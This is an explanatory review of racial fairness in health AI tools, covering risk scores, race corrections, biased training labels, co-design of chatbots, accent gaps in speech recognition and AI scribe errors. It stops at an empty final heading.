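# Racial Fairness in Health AI: Inclusive Design, Biased Records and Adaptation to Subgroups

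## What are health AI tools, and how can they treat racial groups unequally?

Health AI tools are computer programs that use information about a person to produce a score, an estimate, a reading of an image or written advice about care. Clinicians use many of them in electronic health records as clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician or patient a score, warning or recommendation. The public uses others directly on phones. Racial fairness in these tools depends partly on who can and does use them, and partly on how well they work for each group. Most of the research comes from the United States and compares Black patients with White patients, so there is less evidence about other groups and countries.

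### Four kinds of tool

A risk score estimates a patient's chance of a particular event within a stated time. American doctors use one to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attack or stroke. In 2013 two US heart associations introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations for this purpose. Researchers had built them from four community studies with more than 24,000 participants, according to the review *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*. A replacement called PREVENT followed in 2023. Its developers used data from 3.2 million adults, 13% of them Black according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. The inputs the American Heart Association lists for patients include blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes and smoking, plus an optional zip code as a rough guide to neighbourhood conditions.

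A reference equation estimates what a measurement should be in a healthy person, so a clinician can judge whether a patient's result is low. In lung-function testing, for example, the equation might give 4.0 litres as the expected breath for someone of a patient's age, sex and height. A patient who manages 3.0 litres is then at 75% of the expected value. Lung equations have also included a race correction, a term that changes the estimate according to the patient's recorded race. If the correction lowers the expected breath to 3.4 litres, the same 3.0 litres becomes 88% of the expected value and the patient looks healthier. These equations are older and simpler than what most people now call AI, but they raise the same problem because they too were fitted to measurements from past patients.

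An image model takes a picture, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns a likely diagnosis. In *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, Michelle Tong and Samantha Artiga describe how skewed collections of skin images have produced models that are less accurate on darker skin.

Chatbots are the newest kind of health AI tool. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of writing. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

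### How a model learns from past cases

To build a risk score, developers collect data on many people. Each person's data includes inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and a label, the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict. For a heart-risk score, the label is whether the person had a heart attack or stroke in the following years. A fitting procedure then chooses a weight for each input so that the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

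The Pooled Cohort Equations use a standard method for this, the Cox model. The calculator multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results to get a sum, L. It then computes

risk = 1 − S^exp(L − M)

where M is the average sum among the people studied and S is the share of people with that average sum who go ten years without a heart attack or stroke. If S is 0.95, an average person has a risk of 5%. Someone whose sum is 0.7 above average has a risk of about 10%. That percentage is the score.

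To turn a score into a recommendation, someone must set a decision threshold, the level above which the tool recommends action. For years the usual threshold for a statin was a ten-year risk of 7.5%. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026) gives lower thresholds for use with PREVENT, with treatment reasonable from 3% and recommended from 5%, after a conversation between doctor and patient.

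Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the tool flags who would never have had a heart attack. A false negative is a person the tool does not flag who goes on to have one. In the invented example below, each group has 100 patients, 10 of whom will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | False positives | False negatives | Correctly passed over |
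|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 7.5% | 25 | 7 | 18 | 3 | 72 |
| Group A, threshold 5% | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 | 59 |
| Group B, threshold 7.5% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 79 |

Lowering the threshold for Group A means the tool misses two fewer people, but 13 more take a drug they did not need. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the score perfectly separates patients who will have a heart attack from those who won't. Group B has the same number of future heart attacks as Group A, yet at the same threshold the tool misses six of them instead of three. Overall accuracy would not show this problem, because the tool correctly classifies more healthy people in Group B and so is right about 83 people there and only 79 in Group A. Researchers have several formal criteria for comparing errors across groups, and these can conflict.

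Real changes to risk equations and treatment thresholds can also affect racial groups differently. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, ran both heart equations on the records of primary care patients at one medical centre in Nashville. Among 36,430 patients not already on a statin, 9,541 were above the 7.5% threshold under the old equations and 2,079 under PREVENT. With PREVENT and a 3% threshold, eligibility was 27.5% higher than under the old system. But this overall increase hid a 4.7% fall among Black patients, while eligibility rose by 32.7% for White patients. The fall doesn't prove harm, because the old equations overestimated risk and some of the people who lost eligibility may not have needed the drug. The study also counted only recommendations and did not track heart attacks.

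Developers train language models differently, first to predict the next word across a huge body of text and then using ratings of the models' answers. These models usually have no single label to predict and show no score, but they can still make both types of error. For example, a chatbot that advises someone having a heart attack to rest at home has produced a false negative.

### Race as a social category that predicts health

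The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct that people devised to sort one another into a hierarchy, and ethnicity as a socially constructed grouping by shared national, cultural or historical background. Ancestry is a person's line of descent. Race is a poor stand-in for ancestry because human genetic variation is continuous and overlaps across racial groups. For example, Americans have long stereotyped sickle cell disease as a Black disease, but the National Academies committee points out that the trait protects against malaria, follows its world distribution, and occurs in people of many racial identities.

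Race predicts health because it tracks people's living conditions and the care they get. *Social determinants of health and premature death among adults in the USA* (Bundy, Mills and colleagues, 2023) followed 48,170 participants in a national health survey. Black adults died before the age of 75 at a rate of 852 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 546 for White adults. After adjustment for age and gender, the rate for Black adults was 1.59 times the rate for White adults. When the researchers also adjusted for eight social factors, including income, employment, food security, education and health insurance, the ratio fell to 1.00. Income accounted for the largest share of the gap, about 24%.

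A handful of survey questions may not be able to replace race everywhere. The method assumes that the eight factors lie on the causal path between race and death. Earlier studies with fewer factors explained only part of the Black–White gap. Hispanic adults already had a lower death rate than White adults (a ratio of 0.84), and the same adjustment lowered the ratio to 0.50, so these factors leave much about Hispanic mortality unexplained.

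Race gives a model information about group averages but much less about an individual patient. A model that uses race will assign a wealthy, well-insured Black patient some of the extra risk that poverty and poor access to care create for other people. Better inputs can help. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for predicting hospital deaths whose predictions for Black patients improved once its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education. Recorded race is also unreliable. Definitions of race differ between countries and change over time, and KFF notes that health records often misstate patients' race, with the largest mismatches among people who identify as Hispanic.

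### Low use and poor service

A health tool can fail a racial group because its members don't or can't use it, or because it works less well for those who do. The review *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* describes a model by Veinot and colleagues in which a new intervention can widen health inequalities through access, uptake, adherence or effectiveness. The first three concern use: whether people can get the tool, start using it and keep using it. Effectiveness is how much the tool helps those who use it. *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions*, a protocol for a review of weight-management programmes, makes the same distinction. It adds that a programme may help an ethnic group less, even with equal uptake and adherence, because it wasn't adapted to their culture or circumstances.

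The evidence synthesis *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors* found lower participation among older, poorer, less educated and rural people. It warns practitioners not to attribute this to weak motivation before checking what using the tool requires.

Low use does not always follow racial lines. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 35% of Black adults and 39% of Hispanic adults used chatbots for health, compared with 29% of White adults. The figure for Asian adults, whom the survey reached only in English, was 56%. The gap by education was larger than the gap between Black and White adults, with 44% of college graduates using chatbots for health and 23% of people with a high school education or less. KFF polling in 2026 found Black, Hispanic and uninsured adults more likely to have asked AI about mental health. For chatbots in the United States, the more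 pressing racial question may therefore be how good the answers are, which usage figures don't measure.

The two failures need different remedies, and fixing low use alone can spread poor service. A hypothetical hospital group offers places on a support programme for people with serious chronic illness, using a risk score trained on past spending. Spending is a poor label for illness because Black patients have often received less care for the same sickness, a problem called label bias. In this example, the score identifies 60 of every 100 White patients who need the programme, but only 40 of every 100 Black patients who do. The hospital group has 1,000 Black patients in need, and only 200 of them fill in the dull web form that feeds the score. Of those 200, 80 get a place and 120 are wrongly told they don't need one.

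Now the hospital replaces the form with a chatbot that it designed together with Black patients. People like and trust it, and 700 of the 1,000 use it. The chatbot relies on the same score as the form, so 280 get a place and 420 are falsely reassured. Every measure of engagement has gone up, but whether the patients are better off depends on what the 500 new users would have done otherwise. If a nurse would have spotted the need of most of them, the chatbot has kept sick people from getting help. If they would have had no care at all, 200 more people have a place and the other 300 may have lost little, though they may now be less likely to keep looking for care. False reassurance is more dangerous when patients trust the tool, and trust may be highest among people with the fewest alternatives. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in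 AI health information among people without regular access to care.

### Four forms of subgroup adaptation

Subgroup adaptation means any deliberate difference in a tool's presentation, predictions or decisions for a particular group. The term covers four distinct practices, and people who argue about whether adaptation is fair often mean different ones.

Different presentation changes the language, pictures, examples or voice but not the calculation, as with the hospital's chatbot. This separation is harder to maintain with language models, because the same system produces both the tone and the medical content, and a request to change one may alter the other.

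Some health tools use a patient's race or ethnicity as an input. A widely used American calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women lower odds. KFF warned that this might lead clinicians to steer them towards another caesarean. The British heart-risk score QRISK3 also uses ethnicity, along with a measure of how deprived the patient's area is.

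Group-specific thresholds use the same score for everyone but change the cutoff for action by group. Some guidelines recommend testing Asian and Pacific Islander patients without symptoms for diabetes at a different body mass index than other patients. In simple cases, this leads to the same decisions as using race as an input. If a calculator adds two points to every Black patient's score and recommends treatment at ten, it recommends treatment for the same people as it would with no added points and a cutoff of eight for Black patients. The displayed score differs, though, and a patient may take it as a fact about their own body.

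Separate models allow the most variation between groups, since every weight can differ. A rise in blood pressure, for example, can count for more in one group than in another. The Pooled Cohort Equations used separate equations by sex and race. But each model needs enough past cases from its own group, and patients outside those groups have to be assigned to one of the existing models. *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk is associated with AT(N)V neuroimaging biomarkers* scored a mixed group of older Americans, using the Black equation for Black participants. It scored Hispanic participants with the equation marked "Other", which it also used for White participants, because no Hispanic weights existed.

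## What does inclusive design change in a health tool?

Inclusive design means designing a tool with and for people whose language, culture, body or circumstances differ from those of its usual users. It mostly changes what a patient reads, hears and answers, and it can leave the underlying calculation unchanged. The usual method is co-design, in which future users help make decisions about the product. *A Critical Literature Review of Health Inequalities* (Gai, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that developers built about half of the health apps on the market without meaningful input from their intended users.

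### How a co-design project runs

Inclusive design starts with recruitment, which determines whose problems the designers hear about. A team at the University of Leicester built My Kidneys & Me, a digital programme that helps people with chronic kidney disease look after themselves, and showed in a trial that it improved patients' knowledge and confidence. But most people in the trial were White, while South Asian people in Britain tend to develop the disease younger and get worse faster. *Perceptions of People From South Asian Backgrounds With Chronic Kidney Disease* (Lightfoot, Billany and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team then recruited South Asian patients. The lead researcher went to community events with an engagement officer who already knew the leaders of local South Asian groups. They recruited ten people with kidney disease, aged 69 on average, who met three times over three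 months at a community centre of their choosing and received £25 an hour. The sessions ran mainly in English, with the officer translating where necessary, so people with very little English could not take part, even though the group later named language as the biggest barrier.

The Leicester team asked for first reactions before explaining digital health tools, so that the explanation would not shape the answers. Then it gave a short talk and asked again. Sessions like these cover practical choices such as which languages to offer, whose faces appear in the videos and who should introduce the tool to the community. Researchers transcribe the discussion, group similar comments into themes and turn those into requirements for the designers.

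After that, people try a prototype, a rough version of the product. In a think-aloud test, users say what they are thinking as they use it, so the designer can see where a question confuses them. Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, tested the survey for their sexual-health project this way with ten people from ethnic minorities. In later interviews they had people try Pat, an existing chatbot from the London charity Positive East. One interviewee complained that Pat "did leap into something very quickly", and the specification for the new chatbot requires an introduction explaining its purpose and limits. The developer would then build that introduction and try it on new users, because the first group already knows how the chatbot works.

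Users also disagree. Some interviewees wanted a single chatbot for all of sexual and reproductive health, while others wanted one for each topic because they expected a specialized chatbot to be more precise. The developer usually has to choose.

### Surface and deep changes

Lightfoot and colleagues distinguish two levels of cultural tailoring, or fitting a tool to a particular cultural group. Surface changes match visible features, such as faces, names, language and the food in photographs. Deep changes reflect values, beliefs and norms, so they alter the assumptions about patients' lives built into the tool.

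For diet advice to kidney patients, the Leicester participants wanted the tool to ask people what they don't eat, and whether the reason is religious or personal, before it recommends anything. Replacing a picture of a roast dinner with one of dal would leave the advice unchanged. They also wanted the tool to address Ramadan, when patients may wonder whether they can have treatment while fasting. One participant explained that Muslims who genuinely need treatment can postpone the fast. Participants thought that people would take such a message more seriously from a faith leader than from a health professional.

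Participants said that relatives who interpret for a patient sometimes choose what to pass on, which leaves the patient without the information to make a decision. A tool that speaks to patients in their own language gives them the information directly, though some patients may want the relative involved.

Some participants mistrusted professionals from their own community because they feared private information would spread through it. Participants also described older people who trusted White doctors more, which they attributed to past social hierarchies and did not expect in younger generations. Earlier research, by contrast, had often found that patients prefer clinicians of their own race. The group still wanted the patients in the videos to be South Asian, so matching ethnicity would help when casting patients but could put some people off when casting professionals. Ten people from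 one city can't establish what South Asian patients in general prefer, but their views show the risk of guessing preferences from ethnicity. Gai and colleagues make a similar point about Black communities in England, whose African, Caribbean and mixed-heritage members differ in religion, language and history.

Past discrimination can also give people good reason to be wary. Gai and colleagues report that Black people are 3.5 times as likely as White people to be detained under the Mental Health Act, the law that allows compulsory treatment in England. Users may fear that an honest answer to a mental-health chatbot could lead to detention. Telling them who can read the conversation and what would make the service contact someone else would help more than a warmer tone.

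### The UK sexual-health chatbot project

Nadarzynski and colleagues wanted to know what people from ethnic minorities would tell a chatbot that assesses whether they need a test for sexually transmitted infections. Embarrassment and shame make some people less likely to discuss their sexual health with a clinician, who may then not offer a test. To recruit participants, the team contacted more than 30 charities and community organisations, handed out leaflets in ethnically diverse areas and advertised on the radio. Between January and August 2022, 1,287 UK adults completed the survey, of whom about 28% were Asian, 26% Black and 28% White.

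Respondents rated their discomfort with disclosing 21 kinds of information to a chatbot on a five-point scale. Average discomfort was 1.66 for demographic facts such as age, 2.26 for sensitive health information such as symptoms, and 2.56 for identifying details such as a name or phone number. Ratings did not differ significantly between ethnic groups in any of the three categories. The strongest predictor of discomfort was a person's attitude to sexual-health chatbots.

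About 65% of respondents were comfortable discussing sexual health with a professional, so a chatbot would mainly help the rest. In 41 follow-up interviews, one person did not want to raise sexual concerns with a male doctor. Another said the stigma in Colombia was so heavy that people there might prefer to tell a machine. Interviewees thought a chatbot unsuitable for subjects that need a lot of empathy, such as sexual abuse.

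Most of the design principles follow from these answers. The chatbot should tell users what data it collects, how it stores them and who may see them. It should explain why it is asking each question, because unexplained questions about minority status could make people suspicious. It should work in several languages, use words that don't shame people, and finish with a clear next step. The team settled on 15 to 20 questions because interviewees thought too few would lead to generic advice and too many would make people give up. Many interviewees also wanted to book an appointment inside the chat.

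Most interviewees wanted the chatbot to ask about behaviour that affects risk and to rely less on demographic information. One objected to any assumption based on skin colour. Although the project was designed around ethnic minorities, it led to a request for better wording and the same criteria for everyone, which would change the chatbot's presentation without making race an input.

Respondents reported how comfortable they would feel, but the researchers did not observe what they actually disclosed. About 60% were in their twenties and nearly two-thirds had a degree, so people with little access to technology were probably under-represented. The survey also closed before ChatGPT came out. A panel of six people from ethnic minorities met seven times to help interpret the results and refine the concept, but the project did not test whether the chatbot would lead more people to get screened.

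### Barriers that tailored content leaves in place

Lightfoot and colleagues recommend that professional translators write a health tool's material directly in the patients' languages, because the accuracy of tools like Google Translate varies greatly in medical settings and word-for-word translations often miss the meaning. Someone must also choose the languages. One Leicester participant said over 100 are spoken and warned against translating into a language that only one person might use.

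Even a good written translation doesn't help people who cannot read their first language. The Leicester participants suggested audio with subtitles and clearer pictures. But audio and video use far more mobile data than text, which makes the tool more expensive for people on small data plans. Downloading the files over free wifi would reduce that cost. Participants also asked for printed and face-to-face alternatives, and for mentors who would sit with nervous users the first time.

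Privacy fears depend on both what happens to the data and how the tool explains it. When a clinic records a conversation, patients may get only minimal notice, without meaningful detail about how the audio is stored or which outside companies can access it, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Someone who already worries about confidentiality could reasonably refuse to be recorded.

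### Speech recognition that makes more errors for some speakers

A voice interface helps people who struggle with reading or typing, but only if it recognises their speech. Researchers measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person said. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the software turned "cough" and "chest" into "coffee" and "just", dropped "this" and "um", and added "actually". In a 20-word statement, those five errors would give an error rate of 25%.

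In the best-known comparison of speech recognition by race, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, later tested four systems on people from the Pacific Northwest reading word lists. Zolnoori and colleagues used real conversations between nurses and home-care patients in New York. Error rates in that study were much higher for everyone, partly because patients often gave very short replies and the software assigned some words to the wrong speaker.

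| Test | Speech | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial systems | Matched utterances | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues, four commercial systems | Word lists | 20% | 15% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues, Amazon's general system | Home-care visits | 50% | 33% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues, Amazon's medical system | Home-care visits | 54% | 37% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues, OpenAI's Whisper | Home-care visits | 75% | 72% |

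The home-care figures are medians and the others are averages. The difference for Whisper was not statistically significant. Both newer studies are small. Scott and colleagues tested the systems in 2022 with four speakers per group, and Zolnoori and colleagues transcribed speech from five Black and five White patients. Scott and colleagues also found average error rates of 23% for Chicano speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington State. In their test, IBM's system had an error rate of 21% for both Black and White speakers but 35% for Chicano speakers.

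Much of the gap comes from the way systems handle African American English, a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues found the gap just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases, which points to pronunciation more than vocabulary. Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied two features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. They found that grammar matters too, because leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised errors across the whole utterance. Shortening a final cluster of consonants, so that "test" becomes "tes", mainly caused errors in that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

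Newer systems may not close the gap on their own. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the systems recognised worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the latest releases widened it again. The recordings cover regional and second-language accents, so the results are not direct evidence about Black Americans. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports considered a range of accents at all, which may help explain the slow progress.

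Newer voice models that answer spoken questions directly also do better with some accents than others. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American speakers and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented speakers, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 6.2% to 11.9%. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8% for the same two groups. None of the four accents in the audit was African American English.

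Word error rate counts every word equally, so dropping "no" from "no chest pain" counts the same as dropping a harmless "um", even though it reverses the meaning. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* lists drug names, measurements, negation and left–right mix-ups among the persistent errors that matter clinically. In the home-care study, both Amazon systems got more medical names wrong for White patients than for Black patients, though the recordings contained only 21 such names. The largest distortions for Black patients were in emotional language, which matters because the researchers hope to use such recordings to predict which patients are at risk.

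Speech recognition also makes mistakes specific to languages other than English. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper about one developer's phone assistant, describes systems that transcribe the Spanish "sí" as the English letter "C", which could cause a patient's answer to a yes-or-no question to be misread. It also reports that general-purpose Arabic systems often get more than 30% of the words wrong when people name medicines.

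### AI note-takers

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician signs. The software can fail even when it transcribes the words correctly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) audited three commercial products on 142 British and American consultations, some of them scripted. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medicines, and some notes of telephone calls described physical examinations that could not have happened. That rate covers all patients together, so it doesn't show whether the notes are worse for some racial groups.

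*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated English–Spanish visits in which actors followed scripts containing deliberate interpreting mistakes. More than half of the mistakes ended up in the notes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient's speech got through more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of AI scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, so it is hard to tell how much of the racial gap in transcription reaches the finished note. The language model that writes the note might use context to repair a garbled sentence, or turn it into a fluent statement that readers don't question.

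### Why co-design can't show whether a score is right

People in a design session will notice a question that offends them, a word they don't know or, if they can see the transcript, a mistake in it. They can't tell that a risk assessment is wrong, because that only shows up in a laboratory result or an event years later. Chlamydia, for example, often causes no symptoms, so an infected person whom a chatbot places at low risk may have no reason to object.

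Such a mistake could matter a great deal. Nadarzynski and colleagues asked respondents what they would do after receiving different messages from a sexual-health chatbot.

| Risk compared with people of the same age | Visit a clinic | Call a clinic | Order a home test | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 9% | 20% | 42% |
| Average | 19% | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| Higher | 51% | 17% | 14% | 4% |

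If people act as they predicted, 42 of every 100 infected users whom the chatbot wrongly calls lower risk will do nothing, compared with 4 of every 100 it correctly calls higher risk.

Design sessions are also too small to reveal such errors. Suppose that 5% of users have an infection. A panel of ten then has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including nobody who is infected, so it can't expose a single missed case. A group of 41 interviewees would include about two. The margin of error for the share of infections that the chatbot catches is roughly

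1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is that share and n is the number of infected people in the test. With p at 0.5, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 100 infected people, which means testing about 2,000 users in every ethnic group that the team wants to check. Everyone needs a laboratory test, including the people the chatbot called low risk, or the missed infections will never show up.

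Co-design can make a tool more accurate by improving its inputs. For example, people who understand why a chatbot asks about condom use may answer more honestly. Co-design can also make a tool less accurate, for instance if users find the questionnaire tedious and the developer cuts a question that helped identify infections. Changes in wording may affect whether people act on the tool's advice. Nadarzynski's interviewees strongly discouraged messages about disease risk and preferred a chatbot to say that someone was eligible for screening. Yet half of the survey respondents said they would go to a clinic if told they were at "higher risk", and the survey did not ask how they would respond to "eligible". A team that makes such changes needs to test the revised tool's accuracy in each group and find out whether people still act on its advice.

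## Does inclusive design raise use and improve health?

Making a health tool easier to use can attract more people from ethnic minorities, and the best evidence for this comes from a therapy chatbot in England. There is much less evidence that adapting a tool to a particular racial or ethnic group attracts even more of them, and trials have not yet shown that this adaptation improves health.

The strength of the evidence depends on what a study measured. Stated intention is the weakest evidence, because people often don't do what they say they will in a survey. Actual use, such as signing up for an app or sending in a referral, is stronger. The care people then receive is stronger still, and a change in their health is the strongest.

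People drop out at every step between saying they would use a tool and getting care. Suppose a clinic texts a chatbot link to 1,000 women who are overdue for a mammogram, and 500 say they would use it, 200 open it, 80 book and 60 turn up. If a new design raises the number who say they would use it to 600 but the later numbers stay the same, no more women get screened.

### A breast-screening chatbot for Black women

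Black women in the United States are more likely than White women to get a late diagnosis of breast cancer and to die of it. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) worked with Cierra Sisters, a breast cancer support organisation in Washington State, on a chatbot that would contact Black women and help them book a mammogram. They wanted to know how the chatbot should present itself.

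Four versions of the chatbot each had a Black woman as the character. She was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and she spoke either directly, with commands, or politely, with questions such as "would you like…?". A fifth version, the control, gave the same facts about breast cancer in Black women but had no name, picture or personality.

In late 2022, Black women aged 40 to 74 from two online survey panels each watched one randomly assigned version of an animation showing the chatbot's opening messages. They never used the chatbot. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it and how likely they would be to book a mammogram with it, and 494 gave usable answers.

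| Version | Women | Average trust | Average intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No character (control) | 111 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 96 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 94 | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 89 | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 104 | 3.68 | 3.58 |

Neither trust nor intention differed significantly across the five versions. If the versions worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 29% of the time for trust (p = 0.29) and 7% of the time for intention (p = 0.07).

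The polite doctor scored higher than the control in one-to-one comparisons, by 0.20 points on trust and 0.34 on intention (both p = 0.04). The gain in intention is about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as small, and it may be due to chance. The study compared four versions with the control on two outcomes, which makes eight comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% cutoff would be about one in three (1 − 0.95^8). They overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower, but a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, which neither result meets.

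It is also unclear whether politeness was responsible, because women who saw the polite versions did not rate them as significantly more polite than the direct ones. The researchers had predicted that the direct versions would do better, because older Black adults in earlier interviews had preferred directness.

The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest gain, since it fell short of the 535 women the researchers had planned for. Even if the polite doctor had clearly done better, that would not have shown that a Black character helps, because all four characters were Black and the control also discussed Black women's risk. To test the effect of the character's race, the researchers would have needed to add a polite doctor of another race, or of no stated race.

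### Stereotyping as a side effect

The women's written comments suggest strong reactions in both directions that the averages do not show. Many liked seeing a Black character, and one wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." Others found the same character insulting. Eleven of the 180 women who commented on a doctor version called the name "Dr. Ebony" stereotypical or patronising, and five of the 187 who commented on a survivor version made the same objection to "Ebony". One woman thought "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have worked just as well. Another pointed out that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hooped earrings.

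Trust scores varied more among women who saw a character (standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.76) than among those who saw the control (0.59), as one would expect if the character pleased some women and put others off.

Community involvement did not prevent the problem. The founder of Cierra Sisters chose the picture, and a member of an earlier focus group suggested the name. A name that sounds friendly within a community may sound like a caricature when a hospital uses it.

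Some women also objected to the messages. One disliked that the chatbot gave no reason when it said Black women die more often, because this left the impression of "some flaw in being a Black woman." She wanted it to mention the environmental and economic causes. Several women distrusted the survivor character because it said a mammogram had saved its life, and a chatbot can't have had breast cancer.

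Langevin and colleagues used scripted messages to avoid language-model errors, and participants found the scripts repetitive. A current language model could answer questions about why death rates differ, but the developer would have to check its answers. The team has since held more design sessions and is adding a limited amount of generated text.

### A therapy chatbot that raised referrals

Evidence about actual use comes from NHS Talking Therapies, the public service in England that treats anxiety and depression. Most of its patients refer themselves. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) studied Limbic Access, a chatbot that opens automatically on a service's website. It collects contact details and gives people standard symptom questionnaires, which services had usually left until a first phone call. The researchers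 describe no version designed for a particular ethnic group.

The study compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not. The comparison services offered a web form and had similar numbers of referrals before the launch. The data covered about 129,400 patients. From the three months before the launch to the three months after, referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others.

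The rise in referrals was larger for ethnic minorities. *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary on the final version of the study in *Nature Medicine*, reports a 29% rise for this group. The 2023 preprint reported 31%, compared with 15% for White patients. The developers' later summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, reports rises of 39% for Asian patients and 40% for Black patients.

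Such percentages can sound larger than the change in who is referred. With the preprint's figures, a service that had 1,000 White and 200 ethnic minority referrals before the launch would have 1,150 and 262 afterwards, raising the ethnic minority share of referrals from 17% to 19%.

This was an observational study in which the services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have been more open to new ideas or keener to recruit patients. The researchers answer that none of the services launched it as part of a wider digital programme and that the rise closely followed the launch. Five of the six researchers worked for Limbic and held shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant to the company.

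The figures by ethnicity are weaker evidence than the overall comparison. In the preprint, they cover only the services that adopted the chatbot, so ethnic minority referrals may have been growing faster across England anyway.

Better record-keeping might also explain part of the rise. In the preprint, referrals rose by 18% for women, 16% for men and 235% for non-binary people, yet the total rose by only 15%. The mismatch may be because the totals and the group figures came from different official reports. It would also appear if fewer records were missing gender or ethnicity once a chatbot asked everyone for these details. Some of the apparent rise in each group would then come from recording these details more often, not from new patients.

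If the gain is real, ease of use is the most obvious cause. Patients did not have to look for the chatbot, and it worked at night and guided them through a long list of questions. In comments from 42,332 patients who had finished a referral, the most commonly mentioned benefit was convenience. Many also liked not having to talk to a person, but, as Sin points out, the web forms at the comparison services did not involve a person either.

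Convenience may not fully explain the larger gain among ethnic minorities. Asian and Black patients mentioned convenience less often than White patients did, and more often wrote that the referral had made them realise they needed help. Answering the symptom questionnaires early may have prompted this realisation. The researchers sorted the comments with a moderately accurate text classifier. The comments came only from people who had completed a referral, so they don't show why others gave up.

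### From referral to care

More referrals help patients only if the service can treat them. Habicht and colleagues found that the change in the share of patients who got an assessment did not differ significantly between the two sets of services (p = 0.76). If that share held steady as referrals grew, more people were assessed in total, but the researchers did not break this result down by ethnicity. With 14 services in each set, the study could also have missed a small decline.

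They estimated that the chatbot had helped about 14,000 additional patients into treatment. That is roughly 9% of the 157,000 people who had used it by then, and 9 percentage points is the gap between the 15% and 6% rises. The figure is therefore an estimate of extra referrals, and some of those people may never have been assessed or treated.

Sin asks what happened to these patients after referral, and warns that making referral easier could simply move the bottleneck to a later stage of care. People with severe symptoms, little money or no internet access may also be least able to use an online referral, with or without a chatbot.

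The evidence on later stages also comes from the developers. Habicht and colleagues cite a separate study of the same services that found better recovery rates. Limbic's researchers have also studied how the chatbot affects assessments, and they state in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* that some of them developed and sold the product. An independent trial that followed patients through to recovery and reported results by ethnicity would be much stronger evidence.

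### An app that fewer ethnic minority women joined

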